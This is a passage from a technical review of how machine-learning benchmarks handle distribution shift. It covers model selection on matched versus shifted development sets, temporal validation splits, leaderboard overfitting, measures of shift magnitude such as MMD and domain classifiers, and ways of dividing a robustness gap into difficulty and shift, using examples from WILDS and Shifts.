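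Compared with matched selection alone, the rule raised accuracy by 0.44 points on TerraIncognita and lowered it by 0.25 points on SVIRO. The average difference was +0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, and the rule did worse in nine of the 14 test domains. Effects on single domains ranged from −4.3 to +2.7 points. The SVIRO result counts against the idea that more domains make shifted selection work, because the rule had nine training domains to compare there and still did worse in seven of the ten test domains. However, Zaveri tested only one rule and no fixed shifted development set, so the result doesn't contradict the WILDS comparison.

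Some other recent results favour shifted data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six searches over settings for models that outline structures in medical images. In five of them, the setting with the best matched score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. This criterion is easy to meet, because a search with several test sets has several chances to produce a different winner and even small differences count. One difference was only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes the evidence as weaker under a stricter criterion.

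*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which matched and shifted accuracy rose together in some cases, were unrelated in others, and sometimes moved in opposite directions. Because this relation varies so much, a single rule for choosing between matched and shifted development sets is unlikely to work for every benchmark. A shifted development set is worth providing when a benchmark has many domains of the same kind, and the WILDS results give little reason to expect that it will hurt. With only three or four training domains, selecting models on matched data is the safer default.

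### Selection on the test domain

Oracle selection requires labelled records from the place of deployment, which the benchmark is supposed to treat as unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, but they accept it as a diagnostic if researchers label it clearly and limit access to the records. They allowed 20 queries per method, one for each setting, and didn't allow early stopping (ending training when the development score stops improving). Oracle selection beat matched selection by 1.9 points for standard training, which suggests that better selection could still raise scores.

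Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this advantage for four groups of three test domains and found gains from 0.07 to 1.26 points. When they required one choice of settings for all three domains in a group, the gains shrank by 35% to 79%. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains, which reduces the gain from tuning to the test but doesn't prevent it.

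Oracle selection also favours methods with more hyperparameters. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that such methods have more ways to fit the test data, so their lead may come from tuning alone.

Researchers are more likely to tune on the test set when a benchmark offers no alternative. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, came with only a training set and a shifted test set. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), researchers in many papers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and some defended this by noting the lack of a shifted development set. The settings and the stopping point both had a very large effect on accuracy for yes/no and number questions.

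*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still selects models on data from the test domain, and *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does so for one dataset but uses matched selection for another. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on matched selection but also reports oracle results, so readers can see how much the selection rule matters.

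### Validation before a later test

When the test records come from a later period, teams often hold back the latest records before the test for development. For example, a team testing on November and December might train on January to August and validate on September and October. This imitates forecasting, but the model never learns from the two months closest to the test. The development records are also, on average, only one month past the end of training, compared with three months for the test records, so the team selects for a smaller shift than the model will face.

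Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, call these problems training lag and validation bias. They studied them on the eight datasets of the TabReD benchmark, which Rubachev and colleagues had split in this way. To isolate each effect, they compared pairs of splits for three models:

| Change to the split | What stayed the same | Average improvement |
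|---|---|---|
| Move the training period closer to the test | development and test sets | 1.62% |
| Move the development set further from the training period, to match the test better | training and test sets | 0.59% |

The percentages are relative improvements in error or, for classification, in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Cai and Ye then drew the development records at random from the whole period before the test, which let the training records run right up to the test date. This improved test results by an average of 2.17% across eleven models. Such a development set contains near-copies of training records, so scores on it are too good. The test set doesn't have this problem because all its records come from a later period.

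Cai and Ye also tried a split that uses the oldest records for development and trains on everything after them. The training data again reach the test date, and the development set, like the test set, lies outside the training period. This works if the data change by about the same amount over a given interval in either direction. The average improvement was 2.18%, almost identical to that of the random split, and the results were more stable. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with the original split, compared with 154% higher for the random split. Part of this difference arises because the random split's figure includes variation among three different random splits, while the oldest-records split had only one version.

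The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. When Cai and Ye switched to a random split, ModernNCA, a model that looks up similar training records, improved by about 9% on each of Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers, the two datasets they identify as having the most uneven sampling over time. On the other six, it improved by an average of only 0.3%. On TabReD's own temperature dataset, moving the training period closer to the test period made all three models 0.6% to 1.2% worse, perhaps because time of year matters more there than recency.

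When a benchmark fixes the development set, that choice also determines how old the training data are at test time. If models can't train on the latest slice, they all face a lag that a real team could avoid. Removing this lag helped ModernNCA about twice as much as TabM, which combines several neural networks. A designer can fix only the test boundary and let users divide the earlier records, but differences between published scores may then come from the division instead of the model. It is better to provide a default development set and let users train on it once they have chosen their settings.

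### Retraining on the development data

After choosing a model's settings, a team can retrain it on the training and development records together. Most teams would want to, since more data usually helps and the newest records may be the most useful. Zaveri retrains every selected model on all the records from the training domains, including those used for validation.

Whether a benchmark should permit this depends on the development set. Adding the matched set is harmless, and in the Shifts weather data it would enlarge the training set by only 1.6%. Adding the shifted set would change the test, because the model would train on the Snow climate, which was supposed to be unseen. It would also train on data from weeks after the evaluation period, which no forecaster would have. In the camera-trap data, by contrast, the shifted development photographs would add 32 cameras to the 243 in training,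 and the evaluation cameras would still be new.

Retraining leaves no development records for deciding when to stop, so the team has to fix the length of training in advance, usually at the number of steps that worked in the earlier run. Zaveri avoids the problem by giving every model 200 updates in both the search and the final training.

### Repeated use of the same sets

When a team picks the highest-scoring of many versions, it partly selects for luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 will then score about 1.9 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 points. These figures assume independent chance errors. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

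A larger set reduces this kind of luck. The shifted weather evaluation set is so large that the standard error of a model's accuracy would be under 0.1 points if the records were independent. But more records from the same domains can't prevent a team from tuning its model to those domains.

The same thing happens across a research field. Even if each team uses a public evaluation set only once, later teams build on the methods that scored well and drop the others. Shifted development sets become unreliable faster because teams use them constantly, often at every stage of training. Dhar and colleagues list one partial remedy from earlier work, which is to keep a separate tuning set for everyday choices and use the development set only to compare finished models.

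Benchmark organisers have several ways to slow the process:

- Hidden labels stop teams from training on the evaluation answers or scoring versions privately. Each submission still returns a score, and teams that have the inputs can adapt their models to them.
- With a hidden site, such as the Lausanne hospital in the Shifts brain scans, teams don't receive the inputs either, but a long series of submissions can still reveal which methods suit that hospital.
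- Submission limits reduce the number of versions a team can compare. They work only if teams can't get around them with extra accounts.
- Organisers can also return less information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to each reported score. Dhar and colleagues point to the Ladder algorithm, which updates a team's leaderboard score only when a new submission beats its previous best by a set margin.

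None of these measures turns one hospital into a sample of hospitals. Eventually the organisers need to add a new domain.

### Rules a benchmark has to state

Many of these disputes arise because a benchmark publishes its sets without specifying what users may do with them. For a partition like that of the Shifts weather data, these would be sensible defaults:

| Step | Matched development set | Shifted development set | Evaluation sets |
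|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | yes | yes | no |
| Choosing hyperparameters | yes | yes | no |
| Calibration | yes | yes, if reported | no |
| Final retraining | yes | no | no |

Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertainty estimates until they agree with its actual errors. Errors in predicted temperature are larger on the shifted records, so a model calibrated on matched records will be overconfident on shifted ones. Calibrating on shifted records would help there but make the model too cautious in familiar weather. The team should also calibrate on different development records from those it used to choose the model, because the chosen model's errors on the selection records are partly due to luck.

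The rules should also name the metric used for selection. Irie and colleagues found it crucial on both datasets they studied to select separately for each metric, so a model chosen for its average accuracy may not show how well the same method can do on rare species. Limiting the number of settings each team may try, or at least requiring teams to report it, keeps a large computing budget from being mistaken for a better method.

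Organisers who release evaluation inputs without labels must decide whether to allow training on them. Koh and colleagues treat such training as a separate problem, because once a model has trained on unlabelled images from a new hospital, its results there no longer show how it performs on an unseen hospital.

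## Measuring how far each shifted split lies from the training data

Shifted development and evaluation sets can have the same kind of shift but differ greatly in its severity. Designers can check for this by measuring the shift magnitude, which is a split's distance from the training data under a stated measure. A model's errors are a poor substitute for such a measure, as the baseline scores for the Shifts datasets show.

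### The Shifts baselines on each split

The table below gives the baseline results that Malinin and colleagues published for weather, driving and translation in 2021 and for brain scans in 2022. All are for single models rather than ensembles. The driving model learned by imitating recorded vehicles, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of its predicted paths.

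| Task and metric | Matched dev. | Shifted dev. | Gap | Matched eval. | Shifted eval. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (error in °C) | 1.59 | 2.30 | 0.71 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Precipitation (accuracy, %) | 67.0 | 47.5 | 19.5 | 66.7 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| Driving (path error) | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.142 | 0.829 | 1.084 | 0.255 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 32.04 | 20.65 | 11.39 | 29.52 | 21.00 | 8.52 |
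| Brain scans (overlap score) | 68.54 | 49.33 | 19.21 | 67.59 | 55.79 | 11.80 |

For temperature, the gap is about 40% larger on the evaluation data than on the development data. The driving error rises by 17% on the development data and 31% on the evaluation data. For translation and brain scans, the drop is larger on the development data. A team that judged its model's robustness by the development gap would therefore underestimate the evaluation gap for temperature and driving and overestimate it for translation and brain scans.

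In translation, the gaps differ mostly because the matched scores differ. The two Reddit sets scored nearly the same, but the matched news text in the evaluation set scored 2.5 points lower than the matched text in the development set.

Which shift looks more severe can also depend on the metric. The driving baselines include a likelihood score, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the true path. By this score, the same model did 65% worse on the shifted development data and 64% worse on the shifted evaluation data, so the two shifts look about equally severe. For precipitation, accuracy falls further on the evaluation data, but macro F1 falls slightly further on the development data (22.0 points compared with 21.4).

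### Distance and harm

A larger performance gap between the matched and shifted partitions can mean that the shifted records lie further from the training data, or that the model performs badly under a shift of ordinary size. Malinin and colleagues state that performance generally gets worse as the degree of shift increases. Testing this requires a measure of shift that doesn't depend on the model's errors.

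The Shifts papers contain something close to a measure of this distance. Malinin and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test how well a model's uncertainty separates shifted records from matched ones. ROC-AUC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly drawn shifted record gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn matched one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Task and uncertainty measure | Development | Evaluation | Set with the larger performance gap |
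|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, single model | 68.9 | 79.2 | development |
| Temperature, disagreement within an ensemble | 85.3 | 79.9 | evaluation |
| Temperature, total variance of an ensemble | 63.0 | 66.0 | evaluation |
| Driving, single model | 51.0 | 52.8 | evaluation |

A shift that is easier to detect does not necessarily harm performance more. In translation, the evaluation shift is easier to detect but lowers BLEU by fewer points. For temperature, the ensemble's best detector does worse on the evaluation data, even though the error gap is larger there.

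However, these scores don't measure the distance between two datasets. The records are the same in both rows, so a true distance between them couldn't change, but for temperature the order of the shifts depends on the uncertainty measure. Disagreement compares the predictions of the ten models in the ensemble, while total variance also includes the predicted noise in the weather itself.

The score also reflects only differences that affect the model's uncertainty. If two datasets differ completely in a feature that the model ignores, its uncertainty may be the same on both, and the score will be about 50. If the shifted records are easier to predict than the matched ones, the model will be less uncertain about them and the score will fall below 50, even though the two sets may be easy to tell apart. In the driving data, the scores are close to 50 even though errors rise by up to 31%. Malinin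 and colleagues suggest that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that a new city adds little to the model's uncertainty.

### Four measures of distance

Designers can instead compare the records directly. An invented example helps explain the usual measures. Each weather record has one input, the forecast temperature, and one label, rain or no rain. Split A is 10 °C warmer than the training data throughout. Split B mostly resembles the training data, but 30% of its records come from a heatwave.

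| Records | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 40 °C | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Split A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Split B | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

**A domain classifier** is a model trained to predict which of two datasets a record came from. The designer mixes equal numbers of training and shifted records, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy a on the rest. If the datasets are identical, a is about 50%. One can turn it into a distance between 0 and 1:

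D = 2a − 1

In the example, the best strategy for split A is to assign the 0 °C records to the training data, assign the 20 °C records to the split, and guess for the 10 °C records. This is right 75% of the time, so D = 0.5. For split B, the best accuracy is 65%, so D = 0.3.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares how similar records are within each dataset and across the two. It needs a similarity function k, called a kernel. A common choice for two temperatures x and z is

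k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for equal temperatures and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. If x and x′ are random training records and z and z′ are random shifted ones, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

With a bandwidth of 10 °C, the MMD is 0.66 for split A and 0.40 for split B.

**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the records of one dataset to turn it into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions F and G:

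W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

Turning the training data into split A requires moving the records by an average of 10 °C. For split B, the average is 11 °C because a few records have to move a long way.

**Total variation between label frequencies** looks only at the labels. It is half the sum of the differences in each label's share:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This gives 0.10 for split A and 0.20 for split B. In the Shifts weather data, the share of the most common precipitation class falls by at least 7.9 percentage points between the matched and shifted evaluation sets, so the total variation distance is at least 0.079. For the development sets, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.022.

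Split A is further from the training data according to the domain classifier and MMD, but split B is further according to the other two measures. All four measures are valid, but their rankings can differ because the domain classifier is sensitive to how many records are unfamiliar, while Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to how unfamiliar they are. A paper that reports the size of a shift therefore has to name the measure it used.

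### What the measures miss

When D is measured with a domain classifier, it reaches its maximum of 1 once the two datasets no longer overlap, so moving every record of a non-overlapping split another 20 °C away would not change it. This is a problem for the Shifts weather data, where the features are closely related to season and climate. A good classifier could probably separate both shifted sets from the training data almost perfectly, making them appear equally distant. It could also do this using a feature that is irrelevant to the task.

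MMD depends on the bandwidth σ. Changing σ from 10 °C to 100 °C in the example gives an MMD of 0.100 for split A and 0.108 for split B, which reverses their order. Wasserstein distance has no bandwidth, but it depends on the units. With 123 weather features in degrees, pascals and percentages, the designer has to choose a common scale before adding up distances. Estimates also become unreliable when there are many features and few records.

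A measured distance between the inputs of two partitions may have no effect on the scores. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) used MMD to measure how similar the two sides of each split were. Performance estimates were broadly the same across splits with high similarity and varied most for the two methods with the lowest similarity. But on three linearly separable datasets, the choice of split made little difference at any level of similarity.

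The most serious omission is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label. For example, half the days in the training data might be at 10 °C and half at 0 °C, with rain on 60% of the 10 °C days and none at 0 °C. A new split could have the same temperatures and the same total amount of rain, but with rain on 60% of the 0 °C days and none at 10 °C. All four measures would be exactly zero, but a model that learned to predict rain at 10 °C and dry weather at 0 °C would drop from 80% accuracy to 20%.

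Designers can look for such a change by training the domain classifier twice, once on the inputs alone and once on the inputs and labels. In this example, adding the labels raises its best accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the label helps identify the dataset even when the inputs are known, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed. With real data, a small improvement may also come from a classifier that hasn't made full use of the inputs.

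Malinin and colleagues tested the same kind of model on the measured and simulated versions of the cargo ship data. Both versions have the same partition and the same kinds of input record, so the input distance between the matched and shifted sets should be about the same in each.

| Engine power used as the label | Matched error (kW) | Shifted error (kW) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,084 | 1,116 | 3% |
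| Measured | 1,296 | 1,985 | 53% |

Most of the increase on the real data probably comes from influences that the inputs don't capture. But some of the difference between the real and simulated results may arise because the simulation is a simpler function for a model to extrapolate. Someone who measured only the distance between the inputs would have expected similar results on both.

### Dividing a performance drop into parts

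In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) estimate how much of the drop in performance each kind of change in the data accounts for, rather than measuring how far the data moved.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the shifted one. For a given input x, let R_P(x) be the model's average error on training-like records with that input, and R_Q(x) its average error on shifted records with the same input. A difference between R_P(x) and R_Q(x) reflects a change in the relation between input and label, because the input is the same. But one can only compare them for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

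s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the two datasets. The total rise in error is then the sum of three parts:

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | the shifted data contain more of the inputs that were already difficult |
| Changed relation | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | the same inputs now go with different labels |
| New inputs | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training |

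Suppose that, in the earlier example, a model predicts rainfall with an average error of 1.0 mm on matched records at 0 °C and 2.0 mm at 10 °C. In split A, its error is 2.5 mm at 10 °C and 4.0 mm at 20 °C. The average error rises by 1.75 mm, from 1.5 mm on the matched records to 3.25 mm on the shifted ones. Only 10 °C occurs in both datasets, so the shared distribution consists entirely of 10 °C records.

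- The harder mix adds 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 mm.
- The changed relation adds 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 mm.
- The new inputs add 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75 mm.

With many features, nobody can list the shared inputs by hand, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier to estimate the probability that a record came from the shifted data, after adjusting for any difference in the sizes of the two datasets. They weight each matched record by that probability and each shifted record by the probability that it came from the matched data. This gives substantial weight to records that the classifier can't place with confidence and almost none to those that clearly belong to one dataset. The weighted average errors estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], and subtraction gives the three parts. The errors must come from records that the model didn't train on, or overfitting would look like a shift.

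### Three tests of the decomposition

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between the features and employment. This is correct, because people with the same recorded features differed in education. When they added education to the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

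They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Most of the loss came from new inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, where the training data included every age but overrepresented young people, the harder mix accounted for more of the loss than before. Reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

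In the third test, Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to the features that a neural network computes from each WILDS satellite image. For a network with standard training, most of the loss came from differences in these features between the earlier and later images. They compared this network with one trained using DANN, a method that trains the network to produce features from which a classifier can't tell the two periods apart. DANN reduced the loss from feature differences, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and the DANN network was no more accurate on the later images than the standard one.

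To compare several models on the same split, researchers should measure the distance between the shifted split and the training data once, on the original inputs or with a fixed network that isn't part of the comparison. If they measure it in the features of the model under test, a method can make the distance small without becoming more robust.

The decomposition requires labels for the shifted records, which a benchmark designer has but a user in a new setting often lacks. The split between "harder mix" and "new inputs" is also partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, and other definitions of the shared distribution are possible. They found that their main conclusions didn't depend much on which definition they used.

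Low overlap is a greater concern for the Shifts weather data. If a domain classifier can almost perfectly separate winter records in mild climates from summer records in snowy ones, the shared distribution will consist of a few unusual records. The estimate of the changed relation will then be noisy and apply to hardly any of the data. The method lets a designer increase overlap by replacing the full input with a coarser summary, such as the forecast temperature and humidity, but any influence missing from the summary will show up as a changed relation.

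### Which changes matter most in tabular data

Two large studies of tabular data from 2023 emphasise different causes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five datasets with over 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the relation between input and label were the most common kind. It also argues that existing benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on changes in the inputs, so their findings may not hold when the relation changes.

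Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, education and credit. The size of the accuracy gap had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in label frequencies. The researchers found no clear relation between the gap and their measures of the other two kinds of shift. The four tasks with the largest changes in label frequencies also have the four largest gaps:

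| Task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Will a student answer the next question correctly? | new schools | 34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | different estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Does a person on a low income have public health insurance? | disability status | 14.5 |
| Does a college have a low completion rate? | different types of institution | 11.2 |
| The other 11 tasks | various | 1.3 to 6.3 |

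These four tasks probably produce much of the correlation. It is hard to know whether the correlation would hold elsewhere, because there are only 15 tasks and Gardner and colleagues chose them all because standard models had a significant gap on them. Accuracy is also especially sensitive to label frequencies. A model that tends to predict the most common answer in its training data loses accuracy when that answer becomes rarer.

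The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Label frequencies depend on both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels, so they usually change when either one does. A correlation with label frequencies therefore doesn't establish the underlying cause. An exploratory analysis by Gardner and colleagues suggests that changed inputs explain more of the remaining gap than a changed relation does, but they call for more work to confirm this. For a new dataset, it is safer to run the decomposition than to assume either answer, since it takes little extra work once a baseline model exists.

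A single figure for the whole split can also hide which subgroups lose the most performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests for detecting subgroups with a large loss in performance and then identifying which features' shifts could explain it. In the weather data, such a test might show that a moderate average loss comes almost entirely from a few coastal stations.

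### A graded series of splits

Researchers can deal with unequal severity by replacing the single shifted split with several, each further from the training data than the last. They can then compare models across this range of distances instead of at a single arbitrary one.

*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) uses SPECTRA, a method by Ektefaie and colleagues (2024), to vary the similarity between training and test sets of patient records. The user first defines when two records count as similar. SPECTRA then removes similar patients step by step, producing a series of splits with less and less overlap between the two sets. The splits range from nearly random ones to ones where no training record is similar to a test record. The researchers train and test a model on each split and plot its performance against the overlap. The area under this curve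 summarises how well the model generalises.

Removing records can distort the curve, because a split with less overlap may also have less training data. Part of the drop in performance would then come from the smaller training set. To prevent this, designers can cut every training set in the series to the size of the smallest one.

A dataset may also contain too few unusual records for the far end of the series. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict the activity of PROTACs, drug molecules that make cells break down a chosen protein. The researchers limited how similar a test molecule could be to any training molecule, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the limit in steps from 0.95 to 0.50. At 0.95, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.898, almost the same as the 0.902 from a random split. At 0.50, they couldn't compute a score because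 each test set typically had no more than four molecules left, often all with the same label. They note that starting from a grouped split, such as one by protein, would leave more records at this end.

*Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) uses a single test set but controls its composition. For one protein, a random split gave a test set in which 88% of the molecules were highly similar to training molecules, so poor results on the rest hardly affected the average. The researchers built a test set spread more evenly over three levels of similarity, and each model's performance on it tracked the level of similarity. This design works well if users want to see the three levels separately, but an average over them depends on the mixture the designer chose.

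When no natural series exists, researchers can generate one. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to apply changes to pictures at continuously increasing strengths, and records the point at which each classifier fails. The classifiers ranked differently under different types of change, and some of these differences were too large to be due to chance. A graded series for one type of change therefore doesn't show how classifiers would rank under another. The steps for different types of change also have no common unit, so the third step in snow may not be comparable to the third step in fog.

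### Equal sizes and equal distances

Estimated distances depend on the number of records. Two random samples from the same source differ a little by chance, and small samples differ more. If it rains on 30% of days, the share of rainy days in two random samples of 100 days will differ by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 points for samples of 10,000. A small shifted split can therefore appear further from the training data than a large one just because it has fewer records. In the Shifts translation data, the shifted development set has 1,362 sentences, less than half as many as the shifted evaluation set, so a fair comparison would use 1,362 sentences from each. The designer should also measure the distance between the training data and a matched sample of the same size, to show how much distance is due to chance.

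Training sets of equal size matter just as much when comparing several models. An early example is *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020), a study of medical text classifiers. The researchers formed seven combinations of sentences from three specialties, trained a model on each and tested every model on all seven, which gave 49 results. They kept the total number of sentences the same across training sets and across test sets, so differences in size couldn't account for differences in the scores.

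Shifts can differ in size even when each split holds out the same share of records, as the unequal error increases in the three traffic benchmarks by Navarro and colleagues suggest. The top 15% of records may lie far from the rest when ranked by one property but just beyond them when ranked by another.

A designer who wants two shifted splits at the same distance can select records from each. The steps are as follows:

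1. Train one domain classifier to separate the training data from both shifted splits together, so that all records get a score on the same scale.
2. Sort the shifted records into bands by this score, for example near, middle and far.
3. Draw the same number of records from each band in both splits.
4. Measure the distance of each new split again with a freshly trained classifier, and adjust the bands if the results still differ.

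Suppose each split has 50,000 records. The development split has 30,000 near, 15,000 middle and 5,000 far records, while the evaluation split has 15,000, 15,000 and 20,000. The largest matching selection takes 15,000 near, 15,000 middle and 5,000 far records from each. This leaves 35,000 records per split and discards three quarters of the evaluation split's far records. Those may be the records users most need to know about.

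Designers should not equalise the splits by a baseline model's error instead. That would make the gaps equal for the baseline by construction, and other models' results would depend partly on how much their mistakes resembled the baseline's. Equalising distance in the inputs avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee equal gaps. The two versions of the ship data, for example, have nearly the same input distance but very different gaps.

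### Equal shifts or realistic ones

Equalising the size of the shifts matters most when researchers want to compare kinds of shift. A larger accuracy drop in new cities than in bad weather shows that a model handles new cities worse only if the two shifts are about equally large. Unequal shifts also distort averages. In TableShift, the average drop over the 15 tasks is 8.4 points but the median is 5.1, because the four largest drops make up about two thirds of the total. A method that helped only on those four tasks could appear to be the most robust overall.

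Real shifts differ in how far they lie from the training data, and a user of a weather model needs to know how it will perform in an actual northern summer. If a designer removes the most unusual records until the summer split is as close to the training data as some other split, the score no longer measures that performance. An equalised split may also contain a combination of records that no forecaster would ever meet. Malinin and colleagues wanted the Shifts partitions to be realistic and difficult, and equalising would work against both aims.

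It is better to keep the realistic split for the main score and use graded or equalised splits to help explain it. The PROTAC study's main test, for example, holds out all the molecules for one protein at a time, because this matches how people would use the model on a new protein. The study supplements this test with a series of similarity limits. Comparing the two also showed that the main test was a harder shift than any similarity limit for which the researchers could compute a score.

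A benchmark can report the size of each shift beside every score without changing the partition. For each split, it could publish the number of records, the distance from the training data in inputs and in label frequencies, and the performance of one reference model. The same table should include the matched split, because its distance shows how much of the other splits' distances is noise. The designers need to calculate the distances only once, and they can release the code with the data so that anyone who makes a new partition can measure it the same way.

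## What the gap between matched and shifted scores measures

A model can score lower on shifted records because it was trained on a different kind of record, or because the shifted records are harder for any model, even one trained on records like them. The robustness gap combines these two effects, which need different remedies. If the difference in training data is the cause, adding records from the new setting or using a more robust training method can help. If the records are inherently harder, developers need better inputs or cleaner labels.

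In the WILDS wheat data, the gap reflects both the mismatch with the training data and the greater difficulty of the shifted photographs. A model trained on European fields had an accuracy of 77.1% on other photographs from the same fields and 51.2% on photographs from North America and Australia. Part of the drop may come from denser planting overseas, which would also lower the accuracy of a model trained there. To test this, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the European training photographs with half of the photographs from each overseas session, then tested both models on the other half. The model with mixed training scored 63.3%, which was 13.7 points above the original model's 49.6% but still 13.8 points below the original model's score on European fields.

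The balance differs greatly between sessions:

| Session | Accuracy after European training | Accuracy after mixed training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usask_1, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| KSU_3, United States | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| Terraref_2, United States | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

After mixed training, the KSU photographs are nearly as easy as European ones. The original model therefore failed on the KSU photographs mainly because it hadn't seen such fields. The Terraref photographs stay hard because they have strong contrasts and some wheat heads are hidden under leaves.

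### Dividing the gap into difficulty and shift

Let E(A→B) be the error of a model trained on data A and tested on data B. P is the original distribution, Q is the shifted one, and R is the training data of a reference model that has seen shifted records. The gap is then the sum of two parts:

E(P→Q) − E(P→P) = [E(R→Q) − E(P→P)] + [E(P→Q) − E(R→Q)]

The gap between matched and shifted scores combines the difficulty of the shifted data with the effect of the shift. In a hypothetical example, a model trained on original records has an error of 10% on matched data and 18% on shifted data. The same kind of model, trained on an equally large mixture of original and shifted records, has an error of 14% on the shifted data. Of the 8-point gap, 14 − 10 = 4 points come from difficulty and 18 − 14 = 4 points come from the shift.

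This division depends on several assumptions:

- The mixed model does as well on shifted records as a model could without any shift. This is doubtful, because part of its training data still comes from elsewhere. If a model trained only on shifted records had an error of 12%, the difficulty would be 2 points and the shift 6.
- The two models differ only in the source of their training records. If the mixed model had more records or better settings, some of its advantage would come from those.
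- The shifted records used for training are not near-copies of the test records. Such leakage would lower the 14% and make the shift look larger.
- Giving up some original records does not hurt the mixed model much.

The WILDS satellite images provide a real example that includes a check on the last assumption:

| Training images | Accuracy, images before 2013 | Accuracy, images from 2016 | Accuracy, images from 2017 only |
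|---|---|---|---|
| all from before 2013 | 59.7% | 53.0% | 48.1% |
| half from before 2013, half later | 59.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% |

The original model's accuracy falls by 6.7 points between the earlier and later images, with 4.4 points due to the shift and 2.3 counted as difficulty. But the mixed model lost 0.7 points on the earlier images, presumably because it trained on fewer of them. Its scores on the two sets differ by only 1.6 points, which may be a better estimate of how much harder the later images are. For 2017 alone, the gap is 11.6 points, of which mixed training recovers 6.2. The other 5.4 may include some shift, because the later half of the training images covers 2013 to 2018 and may contain few from 2017.

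The shifted data can also be easier than the matched data, and then the gap can be small even when the shift is large. The model that Koh and colleagues trained on four categories of Amazon reviews predicted 75.4% of the star ratings correctly in those categories and 75.2% in clothing, a gap of 0.2 points. A model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on clothing. Clothing ratings are evidently easier to predict, and this almost exactly cancelled the 7.8 points lost to the shift.

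"Difficulty" here depends on the type of model and its inputs. A higher-resolution camera might make dense wheat easy. The decomposition by Cai and colleagues sorts one model's errors by cause but does not test whether other training data would remove them.

### Five reference settings

To measure the effect of a shift, researchers compare the shifted score with a reference score that represents performance without the shift. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain one. The shifted score always comes from a model trained on the original training set, and the reference score comes from one of these settings:

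| Setting | Training data | Test data | Shifted records used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | shifted | shifted | as many as in the original training set |
| Mixed-to-test | original and shifted | shifted | enough to replace part of the training set |
| Train-to-train | original | matched | none |
| Average | original | all groups together | none beyond those already there |
| Random split | random sample of all records | random sample of all records | their share of the random sample |

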